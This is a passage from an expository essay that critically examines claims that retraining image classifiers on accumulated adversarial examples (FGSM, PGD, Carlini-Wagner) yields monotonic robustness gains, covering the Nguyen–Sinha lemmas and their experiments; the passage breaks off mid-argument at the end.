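# Retraining on accumulated adversarial examples from several attacks, and the claim of monotonic robustness

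## Misclassified regions, attacks and retraining

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, a change too small for a person to notice makes an image classifier assign a picture to the wrong class. A common response is to collect such examples, label them correctly, add them to the training data and retrain the model. An attacker can then search for new examples that fool the retrained model, and the defender can collect those too. Does repeating this process make the model steadily safer, or does the model only stop failing on the examples the defender has collected?

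In *A Learning Approach to Secure Learning*, Nguyen and Sinha (2017) claim that, under ideal assumptions, a model retrained this way gets steadily safer. Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2018) published an expanded version, *A learning and masking approach to secure learning*, at GameSec, a conference on game theory and security. Their argument depends on a particular definition of "safer".

### Accuracy and robustness

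Let X be the set of legitimate inputs. In a digit-recognition task these are readable digits, not noise or ambiguous scrawls. The misclassified region M is the set of all inputs in X that the classifier labels wrongly. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. For images, Nguyen and Sinha suggest measuring it by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. The exploitable region E consists of M together with every input that lies within ε of it:

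E = M ∪ {x : distance from x to M ≤ ε}

E includes M because an attacker can use a misclassified input without changing it. For example, if a car's classifier misreads a certain picture of a stop sign, an attacker doesn't need to alter the picture. If P(E) and P(M) are the probabilities that an input drawn from the data distribution falls in E and in M, then accuracy is 1 − P(M) and robustness is 1 − P(E).

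Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the classifier is wrong on the interval M = [0.4, 0.6]. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can also push inputs into M from either side, so E = [0.3, 0.7]. Accuracy is 80% and robustness is 60%.

Since E always contains M, robustness can never exceed accuracy, and it can be far lower if the errors are spread out. If the single error interval is replaced by five, each 0.002 wide and centred on 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, accuracy rises to 99%. But every number between 0 and 1 is then within 0.1 of an error, so robustness is zero.

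In high dimensions, even a compact set of errors has a large neighbourhood. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved this in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* for uniformly random strings of n bits. For any classifier that errs on 1% of the strings, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits in each can raise the error rate to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. They caution that the result does not cover the distributions that generate images or speech.

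Under this definition, a classifier can be 100% robust and still have errors, as long as inputs never fall on or near them. If retraining removes some errors without creating new ones, the new E is a subset of the old one, so robustness cannot fall. The monotonicity claim is based on this property.

Other definitions of an adversarial example can give different answers. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three by what the classifier's output on the changed input must differ from: the correct label of the changed input, the correct label of the original, or the classifier's own output on the original. The first gives exactly P(E). If the true label switches at 0.5 and the classifier makes no mistakes, M is empty and robustness is 100% under the first definition. Yet with ε = 0.1 an attacker can move any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across 0.5, so 20% of inputs count as vulnerable when the output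 is compared with the original's correct label.

Experimenters mostly use the original label because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, they usually have no labels for the changed inputs. This is harmless as long as no change within the budget alters the true label, which is one reason to keep ε small.

### Attacks as searches

An attack is a procedure that searches for a misclassified input close to a given input x. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) write this as the optimisation problem of finding the input nearest to x that the model puts in a different class. The attacker can also set a limit on the size of the change and look for the most damaging change within it. Most attacks of either kind assume access to the model's weights, which the attacker uses to compute a gradient. The gradient shows which way to change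 each pixel to increase the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. It moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the model's weights and y the correct label. Small changes to hundreds of pixels add up. With ε = 0.25, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

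Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one. Whenever a step leaves the permitted range around x, a projection, written Π, brings it back:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started the search for adversarial examples from a random point within the perturbation budget. In their harder tests, they repeated the search from 20 such points.

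Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change to an input x that makes the model output the class the attacker wants. Their attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where δ is the change and f is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds. A binary search picks the constant c to avoid unnecessary distortion.

None of these methods checks every input within the budget. Gradient search is greedy and can stop at a local optimum, which is why Carlini and Wagner also tried several random starting points. The reached set, the part of M that a given attack can find, may therefore be much smaller than M.

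### Standard adversarial training and accumulated retraining

Standard adversarial training puts the search inside the training process. At each step Goodfellow and colleagues generated FGSM examples against the model as it then stood, and gave them half of the weight in the loss, with the unmodified images getting the other half. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples and stated the goal as a problem with two layers:

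minimise over θ the average, over (x, y), of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. The worst-case risk is the model's average loss against the strongest allowed attack on each input. Theorists still use this notion. For example, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the highest loss within distance ε of each input.

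This method uses each adversarial example for one training step and then discards it. When the same image comes up again, the weights have changed and the search starts from a new point. Danskin's theorem gives a mathematical reason for using the current model. If the loss is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at that maximum also reduces the worst-case risk. Neural networks do not meet the conditions exactly, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

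Accumulated retraining works in rounds and keeps its examples. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, wrote it down as an algorithm that can wrap around any learning method, and tried it on spam filtering and digit recognition. With several attacks, the loop runs as follows:

1. Train the model on the original data.
2. Run each attack against the current model, starting from the training inputs.
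3. Put every successful example in a store, with the correct label of the input it came from. Remove nothing from the store.
4. Retrain on the original data plus the whole store.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when the attacks produce nothing new, or when the computing budget runs out.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the loop ran for 5 to 20 rounds before no attack added anything new.

Nguyen, Wang and Sinha used a variant in which they froze the original classifier and retrained only a sanitising network, which they called a defense learning neural network (DLN). The DLN is trained to undo adversarial changes to an input before it reaches the classifier. They also added another copy of the original data in every round, because the accumulated adversarial examples would otherwise far outnumber it and accuracy on ordinary inputs would fall.

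Accumulated retraining keeps earlier adversarial examples in the training set, which grows with every round. In standard adversarial training, only the weights carry anything over from an earlier attack, and later steps can overwrite them. Danskin's theorem does not support training on stored examples, since they were the most damaging inputs for an earlier version of the model, so accumulated retraining needs a different justification.

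### Fresh attacks and replayed examples

After a round of retraining, the defender can test the new model on replayed examples, which are adversarial examples made against an earlier version, or run a fresh attack against the new model. Replaying takes little compute, but the results can be very misleading.

If an attack on the earlier classifier, which errs on [0.4, 0.6], finds only the errors between 0.4 and 0.5, and retraining corrects all of them, the new model scores 100% on replayed examples. Its misclassified region is now [0.5, 0.6], its exploitable region is [0.4, 0.7], and its robustness is 70%, up from 60% but well below the replayed score. If retraining also made the model misclassify [0.8, 0.9], the replayed score would still be 100%, but robustness would be 40%, below the original 60%.

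In practice, too, a defended classifier can be much less accurate on new adversarial examples than on old ones. In an MNIST experiment in the expanded version of Nguyen and Sinha's paper, a classifier protected by a sanitising network labelled 95.42% of the old Carlini-Wagner examples correctly. Its accuracy was 0.14% when the same attack was run afresh against the protected classifier. Mądry and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2017 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their adversarially trained network got 86.0% right on PGD examples made against a normally trained copy of itself, and 50.0% when the same seven-step attack targeted it directly. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) found that retrained networks can also overfit to the adversarial examples in their training data.

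Old adversarial examples are sometimes harder for a retrained model than fresh ones. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on examples made against the original network and 17.9% on fresh FGSM examples. A fresh attack is the harder test only if its search still works on the new model. It may not work under gradient masking, for instance, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. A careful defender therefore tests the model on both old and fresh examples and counts a failure on either.

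### Robust accuracy as an upper estimate

Most experiments report robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test inputs that a named attack has modified. If the attack succeeds on an input, that input lies in E. If it fails, the input may be safe, or the search may have missed a modification that would have worked. The inputs on which the attack succeeds are therefore a subset of E, so robust accuracy is at least as high as true robustness. This assumes that the modifications leave the true labels unchanged, and it ignores sampling error from a finite test set. Nguyen and Sinha acknowledge that computing robustness from attacked test data, as they and earlier researchers did, presumes an all-powerful attack.

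The accuracies that Mądry and colleagues published for their MNIST network at ε = 0.3 show how much measured accuracy depends on the effort put into searching for adversarial examples. The network is the same in every row.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 restart | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 restart | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
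| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

True robustness is at most about 89%, and the table gives no lower bound. Establishing one requires proving that no adversarial example exists within the budget, an approach Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but substantially harder to carry out.

Combining attacks gives a tighter estimate of robust accuracy. In the interval example, if one attack can only add 0.1 to an input and another can only subtract 0.1, the model fails on [0.3, 0.6] under the first and [0.4, 0.7] under the second, counting inputs that are already misclassified as failures. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%. Counting an input as safe only if it survives both gives the correct value, 60%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) applies this rule to four attacks, on the grounds that attacks with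 similar scores often succeed on different inputs.

An upper estimate can also be too loose to be useful. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first's output probabilities, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced the accuracy of several later defences to near zero with searches that use no gradients. They warned that a model may end up optimised against the attacks used to test it while its worst-case risk remains high. For the same reason, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined thirteen defences, recommends testing a defence against a strong attack designed specifically for it before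 claiming improved robustness.

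## The claim of monotonic robustness and its proof

Tests with specific attacks give only an upper estimate of robustness, so they cannot prove that retraining improves it. Nguyen and colleagues instead compare the regions that the model misclassifies before and after retraining, since robustness cannot fall if the new errors are a subset of the old ones. They argue that training against one attack meets this condition, then extend the argument to several attacks and to repeated rounds of retraining.

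### The sanitising network

Let C be the frozen classifier and D the sanitising network in front of it. The combined classifier is C′(x) = C(D(x)).

For D, Nguyen and colleagues adapted an autoencoder, a network that normally learns to reproduce its input. Each training example has three parts: the image x′ that D receives, the image x that D should return, and the correct label y. In ordinary examples x′ is simply x. In adversarial examples x′ = A(x), the output of an attack A that started from x. Training minimises

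loss = α · ‖x − D(x′)‖ − log p(y | D(x′))

Here ‖x − D(x′)‖ is the Euclidean distance between the original image and D's output, and p(y | D(x′)) is the probability C assigns to the correct label for that output. The constant α sets the balance between the distance and label terms, and the experiments used α = 1. The logarithmic term, the cross-entropy, is about 0.1 when C assigns the correct label a probability of 90% and about 4.6 when that probability is 1%.

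Both terms are necessary. With only the distance term, D could return an image almost identical to x that C still misclassifies, since adversarial examples are almost identical to ordinary images. D could also satisfy the label term alone by replacing every 7 with any pattern that C classifies as a 7, whether or not it looked like the original. The terms conflict on ordinary images that C misclassifies, because leaving such an image unchanged keeps the distance at zero but the label wrong.

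Nguyen and colleagues think of D as an attack in reverse. An attack moves ordinary images into the misclassified region M, and D learns to move them out again. D learns only from the attack's outputs, so the defender doesn't need to know how the attack works. The method also works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities.

Freezing C keeps M fixed while D trains, so the proofs have a constant region for comparison, but C′ can still make new errors. For example, the earlier classifier errs on M = [0.4, 0.6]. If D maps 0.35 to 0.45, and both have the same correct label, C′ misclassifies an input that C alone classified correctly.

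### One attack

Let R be the reached set of attack A. Nguyen and colleagues make two assumptions about D:

- C′ is right about every legitimate input outside M, which means every input that C alone got right.
- C′ is also right about every input in some non-empty subset Z of R.

In Lemma 3.2 they conclude that the misclassified region M′ of C′ is strictly smaller than M, and that C′ is therefore more robust than C. The proof takes only a few lines:

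1. Let x be any input that C′ gets wrong. C′ is right about everything outside M, so x must lie in M. Hence M′ ⊆ M.
2. Z contains at least one input. C got it wrong and C′ gets it right, so it belongs to M but not to M′. Hence M′ ≠ M.
3. Any input within ε of M′ is also within ε of M. So E′ ⊆ E, and P(E′) ≤ P(E).

Step 3 shows that C′ is at least as robust as C, but not that it is strictly more robust, because M can shrink while P(E) stays the same.

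In the interval example, suppose the attack reaches R = [0.4, 0.5] and D corrects all of it without causing new errors. Then M′ = (0.5, 0.6], and robustness rises from 60% to 70%. If D corrects only [0.4, 0.45], robustness rises to 65%. The lemma covers both cases, as well as a D that corrects a single input.

### Several attacks

Since D learns only from the outputs of an attack, a defender can put the outputs of several attacks A₁, …, Aₙ into one training set. If Rⱼ is the reached set of Aⱼ, the attacks together reach the union R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ. The proof of Lemma 3.2 still works with this union in place of R. Another attack can only enlarge the union, so it gives D more errors to correct. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "monotonic robustness improvement property".

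However, Lemma 3.2 compares a classifier with and without a sanitising network, whereas monotonic improvement requires comparing a network trained on n attacks with one trained on n + 1. Suppose that A₁ reaches [0.4, 0.5] and A₂ reaches (0.5, 0.6]. A network trained on A₁ alone corrects [0.4, 0.5], which gives a robustness of 70%. A network trained on both attacks corrects only (0.5, 0.55]. Both networks satisfy the conditions of Lemma 3.2, but adding the second attack returns robustness to its undefended level of 60%.

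The problem is smaller if sanitising is perfect, meaning that D corrects everything the attacks reach. The remaining errors then lie inside M ∖ (R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ), the part of M that no attack reaches. This part shrinks or stays the same as the defender adds attacks.

The limiting claim follows directly. If the attacks together generate all of M, and D has enough data to sanitise perfectly, then C′ is right both inside and outside M, so M′ is empty and robustness is 100% for any input distribution.

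In principle, C′ could classify every input correctly even though C is frozen. As long as C labels at least one image of each class correctly, D could replace every input with such an image of the same class. But D would then have to recognise the class of every legitimate input, which is the task that C was supposed to perform. The theorem therefore moves the difficulty of robust classification into D without reducing it.

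### Repeated rounds and "good memory"

The repeated version applies accumulated retraining to the sanitising network. Let C₀ be the original classifier C, let Cᵢ be C with the network Dᵢ in front of it, and let Mᵢ be the misclassified region of Cᵢ, so that M₀ = M. The network Dᵢ replaces Dᵢ₋₁, so a correction from an earlier round is kept only if Dᵢ also makes it.

Lemma 3.3 has three conditions, which must hold in every round i:

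- The attack on Cᵢ₋₁ finds adversarial examples in a part Rᵢ₋₁ of Mᵢ₋₁.
- Dᵢ has "good memory". If Zᵢ is the largest subset of Rᵢ₋₁ that Dᵢ sanitises correctly, then Zᵢ₋₁ ⊂ Zᵢ.
- Cᵢ is right about every input outside the original M.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Mₙ ⊂ Mₙ₋₁ after n rounds. They show that Mₙ lies inside M by the same reasoning as for one attack. They then write Mₙ = M ∖ Zₙ, where Zₙ is the set of original errors that Dₙ corrects. Mₙ must therefore shrink if Zₙ grows with each round.

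The conditions as written do not fit together. Neither the following objection nor the repair comes from Nguyen and colleagues. Consider some round i after the first:

1. Dᵢ₋₁ sanitises every input in Zᵢ₋₁ correctly, so Cᵢ₋₁ gets all of them right. None of them is in Mᵢ₋₁.
2. By definition, Zᵢ is part of Rᵢ₋₁, which is part of Mᵢ₋₁. So Cᵢ₋₁ gets every input in Zᵢ wrong.
3. Good memory puts every input in Zᵢ₋₁ into Zᵢ as well. Cᵢ₋₁ would have to get these inputs both right and wrong.

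No input can satisfy both requirements, so Zᵢ₋₁ must be empty. Every round except the last must therefore have corrected nothing that its attack found. If ⊂ means that each set is strictly larger than the one before, the requirements cannot both hold with three or more rounds, because Z₂ must contain something that Z₁ does not, but the condition for the third round forces Z₂ to be empty.

The interval example shows where the definition goes wrong. In round 1 the attack reaches [0.4, 0.5] and D₁ corrects all of it, so Z₁ = [0.4, 0.5] and M₁ = (0.5, 0.6]. An attack on C₁ can find errors only in (0.5, 0.6]. Suppose D₂ keeps the old corrections and adds (0.5, 0.55]. The lemma should describe this progress, but under the written definition Z₂ is only (0.5, 0.55], which does not contain Z₁. The equation in the proof also fails, because M ∖ Z₂ would be [0.4, 0.5] together with (0.55, 0.6], although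 C₂ is wrong only on (0.55, 0.6].

The equation does hold if Zᵢ comes from the original M, and the proof reads as if its authors had that in mind. The repair is therefore to define Zᵢ as the set of all inputs in M that Dᵢ sanitises correctly, and to assume that these sets never lose members: Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ Zᵢ. If Cᵢ makes no errors outside M, then

Mᵢ = M ∖ Zᵢ ⊆ M ∖ Zᵢ₋₁ = Mᵢ₋₁

This is the desired result. The inclusion is strict whenever Dᵢ corrects at least one input in M that Dᵢ₋₁ did not. Nguyen and colleagues describe good memory as keeping the earlier corrections "plus possibly more data points". If a round adds no data points, M stays the same.

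In the example, the repaired sets are Z₁ = [0.4, 0.5] and Z₂ = [0.4, 0.55]. The misclassified region shrinks from [0.4, 0.6] to (0.5, 0.6] and then to (0.55, 0.6], while robustness rises from 60% to 70% and then to 75%.

The repaired condition is hard to meet because it covers every correction, including those that D makes by luck. Suppose that D₁, trained on attacks in [0.4, 0.5], also happens to correct [0.58, 0.6]. D₂ then corrects [0.4, 0.55] but gets [0.58, 0.6] wrong again. D₂ has kept every correction that the attacks prompted, yet M₂ contains 0.59 and M₁ does not. Storing old adversarial examples does not prevent this, since no attack found an example in [0.58, 0.6]. To guarantee that M shrinks, D must also keep corrections for which it has no stored examples.

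### The premises and what they already contain

With this repair, the argument for steady improvement and eventual perfection has five premises:

1. Everything that C got right stays right.
2. Each round corrects a non-empty part of the reached set. For strict improvement over the previous round, at least some of these corrections must be new.
3. Each round keeps all earlier corrections.
4. The network has enough capacity, meaning that it can represent sufficiently complex functions, and enough data to learn them.
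5. For perfection only, the attacks jointly cover M.

The conclusion is hardly more than a restatement of premises 1 to 3. M′ is a strict subset of M exactly when C′ makes no new errors and corrects at least one old error. Lemma 3.2 assumes both, and adds only that the attack can find a corrected error, which the proof does not use. Likewise, if C never loses a correct answer, then Mᵢ ⊆ Mᵢ₋₁ and Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ Zᵢ are equivalent, so assuming good memory means assuming that the errors do not increase from one round to the next.

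A lookup table would satisfy premises 1 to 3. For each stored adversarial example, the table returns the ordinary image that the attack started from, if C labels that image correctly. It returns every other input unchanged. Inputs that C labeled correctly are still labeled correctly, each new entry corrects an error, and old entries stay in the table. M therefore shrinks in every round, but the table has no effect on images it has not stored, and robustness may not change at all.

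So once Lemma 3.3 is repaired, the lemmas correctly describe what steady improvement would consist of, but they do not show that training produces it. Whether it does depends on how networks learn from finite data. Only premise 4 concerns that question, and neither proof uses it.

The premises are sufficient for robustness to hold steady or rise, but not necessary. If retraining replaced the errors on [0.4, 0.6] with errors on [0.85, 0.95], premise 1 would fail badly, but robustness would still rise from 60% to 75% because the new exploitable region, [0.75, 1], is smaller. A measured gain in robustness therefore does not show that the premises hold. If a premise fails, the proof no longer rules out a drop in robustness, but retraining may still have helped.

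### Do networks keep what they got right?

If premise 1 holds, C′ makes no new errors, so its accuracy on unmodified images cannot be lower than that of C. In Nguyen and colleagues' first MNIST experiment, training a sanitising network against FGSM reduced accuracy on unmodified test images from 99.45% to 83.11%. C′ therefore mislabelled many images that C had labelled correctly, and Lemma 3.2 did not apply to it.

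A new model can get some inputs wrong that the old one got right, even when its average performance is better. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) studied this with seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, ranked by robust accuracy. Angioni and colleagues considered replacing each model with every other and attacked each one afresh on 2,000 test images. Models with better overall robustness still failed on some images for which the attack had found no adversarial example against the older model. The paper calls these cases robustness negative flips.

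The seven models had different architectures and training methods and did not come from successive rounds of one retraining process. The attack may also have missed adversarial examples against an older model, so some flips may not have been real losses. Still, the experiment shows why a defender cannot infer from a better average that the newer model's errors are a subset of the older model's.

Angioni and colleagues tried to make models keep their correct answers by adding this as an explicit constraint on training:

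minimise the average loss on all examples, subject to: average loss on the examples that the old model got right ≤ τ

Here τ is a tolerance. For robustness, the loss on each example is the highest loss within the perturbation budget, and "got right" means that the old model was correct under every permitted change. In practice, they replaced the constraint with a penalty for differences between the new model's outputs and the old model's on images where the attack does not fool the old model. This penalty reduced negative flips more than the other methods they tested.

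They also proved that the constraint carries over from the training set to new data. If the old model got n₀ training examples right, the new model's true loss on the inputs the old model handled exceeds the tolerance by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₀. The proof assumes a class of models for which training loss approaches true loss as data accumulate, and an optimiser that finds the best model meeting the constraint.

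This is the closest thing to a guarantee for premises 1 and 3, but it is weaker than the lemmas require because it limits the average loss on previously safe inputs, while the lemmas allow no exceptions. Angioni and colleagues also set the training tolerance slightly above zero, partly because real data are limited and noisy. Ordinary accumulated retraining has no such constraint and relies on the network fitting the stored examples without losing robustness on other inputs.

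### Capacity and data

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D needs a large capacity to make use of the growing training set. A network with too little capacity underfits because it cannot represent all the corrections at once, while one with a large capacity and too few examples overfits, learning the training examples without learning to handle similar inputs. They consider perfect robustness practically impossible because it would take too much data, and treat it as a goal to aim for.

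Placing D in front of C adds capacity, since the combination can represent more complex boundaries between classes than C alone. This was not enough in their own work, where accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images fell after training against two attacks. They attributed the drop to the low capacity of D, a single-layer autoencoder.

Nguyen and colleagues also found the sanitising network impractical against attacks that make very small changes, such as Carlini and Wagner's. For these, the paper has a separate defence that adds a little random noise to the classifier's outputs. In the abstract of the published chapter, they describe the learned defence as effective only against "high perturbation attacks". The lemmas apply to any attack for which D meets the conditions, whatever the size of its changes, but those conditions proved hard to meet.

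More data doesn't automatically help, either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 by how often a model got them wrong in the course of training. They then removed 10,000 images from adversarial training and compared the results:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
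| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images from training made the model more robust but somewhat lowered its clean accuracy. The reason seems to be that the model memorises these images. It reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when Lee and colleagues included them in training, and about 0% when they left them out. The model did well on easy images even if it had never seen them. Lee and colleagues also proved, for a simplified two-class problem, that robust accuracy on new data falls as the number of hard training examples rises. The proof assumes that whatever the model memorises about a hard example is open to attack on unseen data, and their experiments partly support this assumption.

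These were hard images from the original dataset, not adversarial examples stored over many rounds. But accumulated retraining stores only successful attacks, so an image that the model keeps getting wrong can enter the store again in every round, and the store may come to consist largely of hard cases. A network that memorises them behaves much like the lookup table. It corrects each stored example and keeps the correction, which satisfies premises 2 and 3 for the store, but it may still misclassify inputs close to the stored ones. A defender can't simply discard every difficult example, because removing up to about 20% of the training images, hardest first, improved robust accuracy, but removing more began to reduce it.

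### Steady improvement without perfection

Even if premises 1 to 4 hold exactly, so that every round removes errors, the process may end far from perfect robustness. In the interval example, suppose the attack reaches only errors below 0.5, and each round corrects half of the reachable errors that remain, starting from the lower end. After i rounds the misclassified region runs from 0.5 − 0.1/2ⁱ to 0.6. Robustness rises in every round, from 60% to 65%, 67.5%, 68.75% and so on, but it never reaches 70%, because the attack never finds the errors between 0.5 and 0.6.

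Premise 5 rules this out by requiring the attacks to jointly cover M. Even a perfect attack, which finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, may not meet this requirement, because it may return only one example for each starting image and miss other errors nearby. For 100% robustness, the attacks would have to find every error within ε of an input that occurs in practice, but they could miss the rest.

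Nguyen and colleagues give the extreme case of a single misclassified point in a continuous space, which a practical attack may have no feasible way of finding. If the only error on the interval is at 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the classifier's accuracy is 100%, but its robustness is 80%, because an attacker can move any input between 0.4 and 0.6 to the error. A defender whose attacks all miss that point has nothing to add to the training set and no sign that anything is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the coverage premise is unrealistic, writing that attacks "rarely explore all of the mis-classified space".

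## What the original experiments measured

The proofs do not establish whether a trained network meets their premises. Nguyen, Wang and Sinha ran different experiments in the two versions of their paper. In October 2017, Nguyen and Sinha trained a sanitising network on two attacks at once, which tests whether adding an attack helps. The expanded version omits those results and reports five rounds of retraining against a single attack. It also uses autoencoders with fourteen hidden layers, whereas the earlier sanitising network had a single layer.

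### Five rounds against FGSM

In the expanded version, Nguyen and colleagues started from an MNIST classifier that FGSM fooled on more than 99% of test images. They then ran five rounds of accumulated retraining. Round i used i copies of the original data and i sets of attacked images. If they used all 60,000 MNIST training images, the fifth round had 600,000 examples.

| Round | Accuracy under fresh FGSM | Gain in points | Clean accuracy |
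|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – | 99.36% |
| 1 | 13.70% | 12.98 | 97.70% |
| 2 | 24.86% | 11.16 | 97.61% |
| 3 | 43.39% | 18.53 | 97.95% |
| 4 | 52.88% | 9.49 | 97.79% |
| 5 | 56.57% | 3.69 | 97.77% |

Accuracy under FGSM rose in every round, consistent with the monotonicity claim. The average Euclidean distance between original and attacked images was 14.99 before retraining and between 13.63 and 14.73 afterwards, so much smaller changes to the images don't explain the rise. The rise is also too large to be sampling error, which is about one percentage point either way with 10,000 test images. But these results come from a single series of retraining rounds, so they don't show how much accuracy would vary across repeated runs.

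The last two gains, 9.5 and 3.7 points, are the smallest. They may be the start of a plateau far below the clean accuracy of 97.77%, but the series is too short to tell. Nguyen and colleagues stopped when a single round took more than 24 hours. On CIFAR-10 the computation became impractical within two rounds, so there is no comparable series for colour photographs.

The clean accuracies show that the lemmas cannot explain the rise. Correct answers on unmodified test images fell from 9,936 to 9,770 in the first round, so the sanitising network made the classifier wrong on at least 166 images that it had previously got right. Premise 1 allows no such losses. Clean accuracy also fell in rounds 2, 4 and 5, so each of those networks made errors that its predecessor had not. The misclassified region was therefore not a subset of the previous one in at least four of the five rounds. The same may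 be true of round 3, since accuracy can rise overall even when some images are newly misclassified.

Retraining may still have made the classifier more robust, as in the interval example, where errors moved to a less harmful place. But the proof gives no reason to expect improvement in the next round or on another dataset.

In a separate one-round experiment with FGSM, the protected classifier got 88.5% of the old FGSM examples right and 13.75% of the fresh ones. The gap was wider with Carlini-Wagner examples, as described earlier. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this attack depends so closely on the boundary between classes that its old examples fail when the boundary shifts slightly. If so, a classifier may score well on old examples after learning very little.

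Even that kind of success can depend on how the attacker measures distance. MagNet, another defence that cleans inputs before classification, also includes a detector for adversarial examples. It withstood Carlini-Wagner examples made against the undefended classifier using Euclidean distance. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* found that MagNet was easily bypassed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 by examples that were also made against the undefended classifier but were based on the sum of absolute pixel changes.

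### The size of the FGSM changes

Robustness is defined for a fixed perturbation budget, and it is hard to work out what budget the FGSM results correspond to. Nguyen and colleagues scaled pixels to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and give ε = 0.03 for FGSM on MNIST. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so one step of that size can move it by at most

0.03 × √784 = 0.84

The reported average of 14.99 is almost 18 times the distance that the stated ε allows. It is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.54, more than half the range from black to white. The CIFAR-10 figures have the same problem, since the stated ε of 0.01 allows a distance of about 0.55 but the reported average is 10.03. Perhaps the attack took many steps, or the experiments used different values of ε from those stated. In the one-round MNIST experiment, the reported average change for FGSM against the undefended classifier is only 4.55,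 which adds to the confusion.

If the distances reported for the five rounds are right, they are large enough to erase a digit completely. Every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so every image is within 0.5 × 28 = 14 of a uniform grey square. An attacker allowed to move each image by 14.99 could turn all the test images into that same square. The classifier would give them all one label, which would match the original digit in at most about 11% of cases. Worst-case accuracy on the original labels can therefore be no higher than that at this distance, and the 56.57% in round five only means that FGSM did not find the most damaging changes.

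Nguyen and colleagues' definition covers only legitimate inputs, so a grey square, which is not a readable digit, would not count as an error. The same restriction makes it uncertain how many of the FGSM images count. The series shows that the networks became better at classifying FGSM images, but it cannot be converted into a value for robustness under either definition.

### Small changes and noisy outputs

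Retraining helped much less against the Carlini-Wagner attack. After one round of training on its examples, accuracy under a fresh attack was 0.14%, compared with 0.03% for the undefended classifier. Nguyen and colleagues report that further rounds brought very little improvement, which they explain by saying that such an attack exposes only a tiny part of the misclassified region.

In the interval example, an attack that starts from 0.35 and looks for the smallest change finds the error at 0.4. If the sanitising network then learns to correct inputs only up to 0.401, the next attack finds an error just beyond that, and at this rate reaching 0.5 takes about 100 rounds. An attack that makes larger changes might reach 0.5 in the first round. If the network then also learns to correct everything between 0.4 and 0.5, one round is enough.

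Because so many rounds would be impractical, Nguyen and colleagues relied on their output-noise defence here. It adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to the logits, the scores a network gives each class before converting them into probabilities. On MNIST, it left clean accuracy at 99.36% and raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack to 93.60%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under that attack from 0% to 77.70%. The noise did not protect against FGSM, and accuracy under that attack stayed at 0.74% on MNIST and 4.19% on CIFAR-10.

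They then combined the defences, adding noise to the classifier in each of the five rounds of FGSM retraining on MNIST:

| Round | Accuracy under fresh FGSM | Accuracy under fresh Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 13.72% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 24.28% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 43.20% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 53.17% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 56.45% | 79.3% |

The error rate under the Carlini-Wagner attack more than tripled, from 5.8% to 20.7%, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a slight decrease in accuracy that stabilises at 79%. The model improved against FGSM at the same time, so a defender who tracked only the attack used in training would have missed the decline.

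The Carlini-Wagner column is itself unreliable, because the noise defence is much weaker than 94.2% suggests. The reason is a short argument about probabilities, which is not in the paper:

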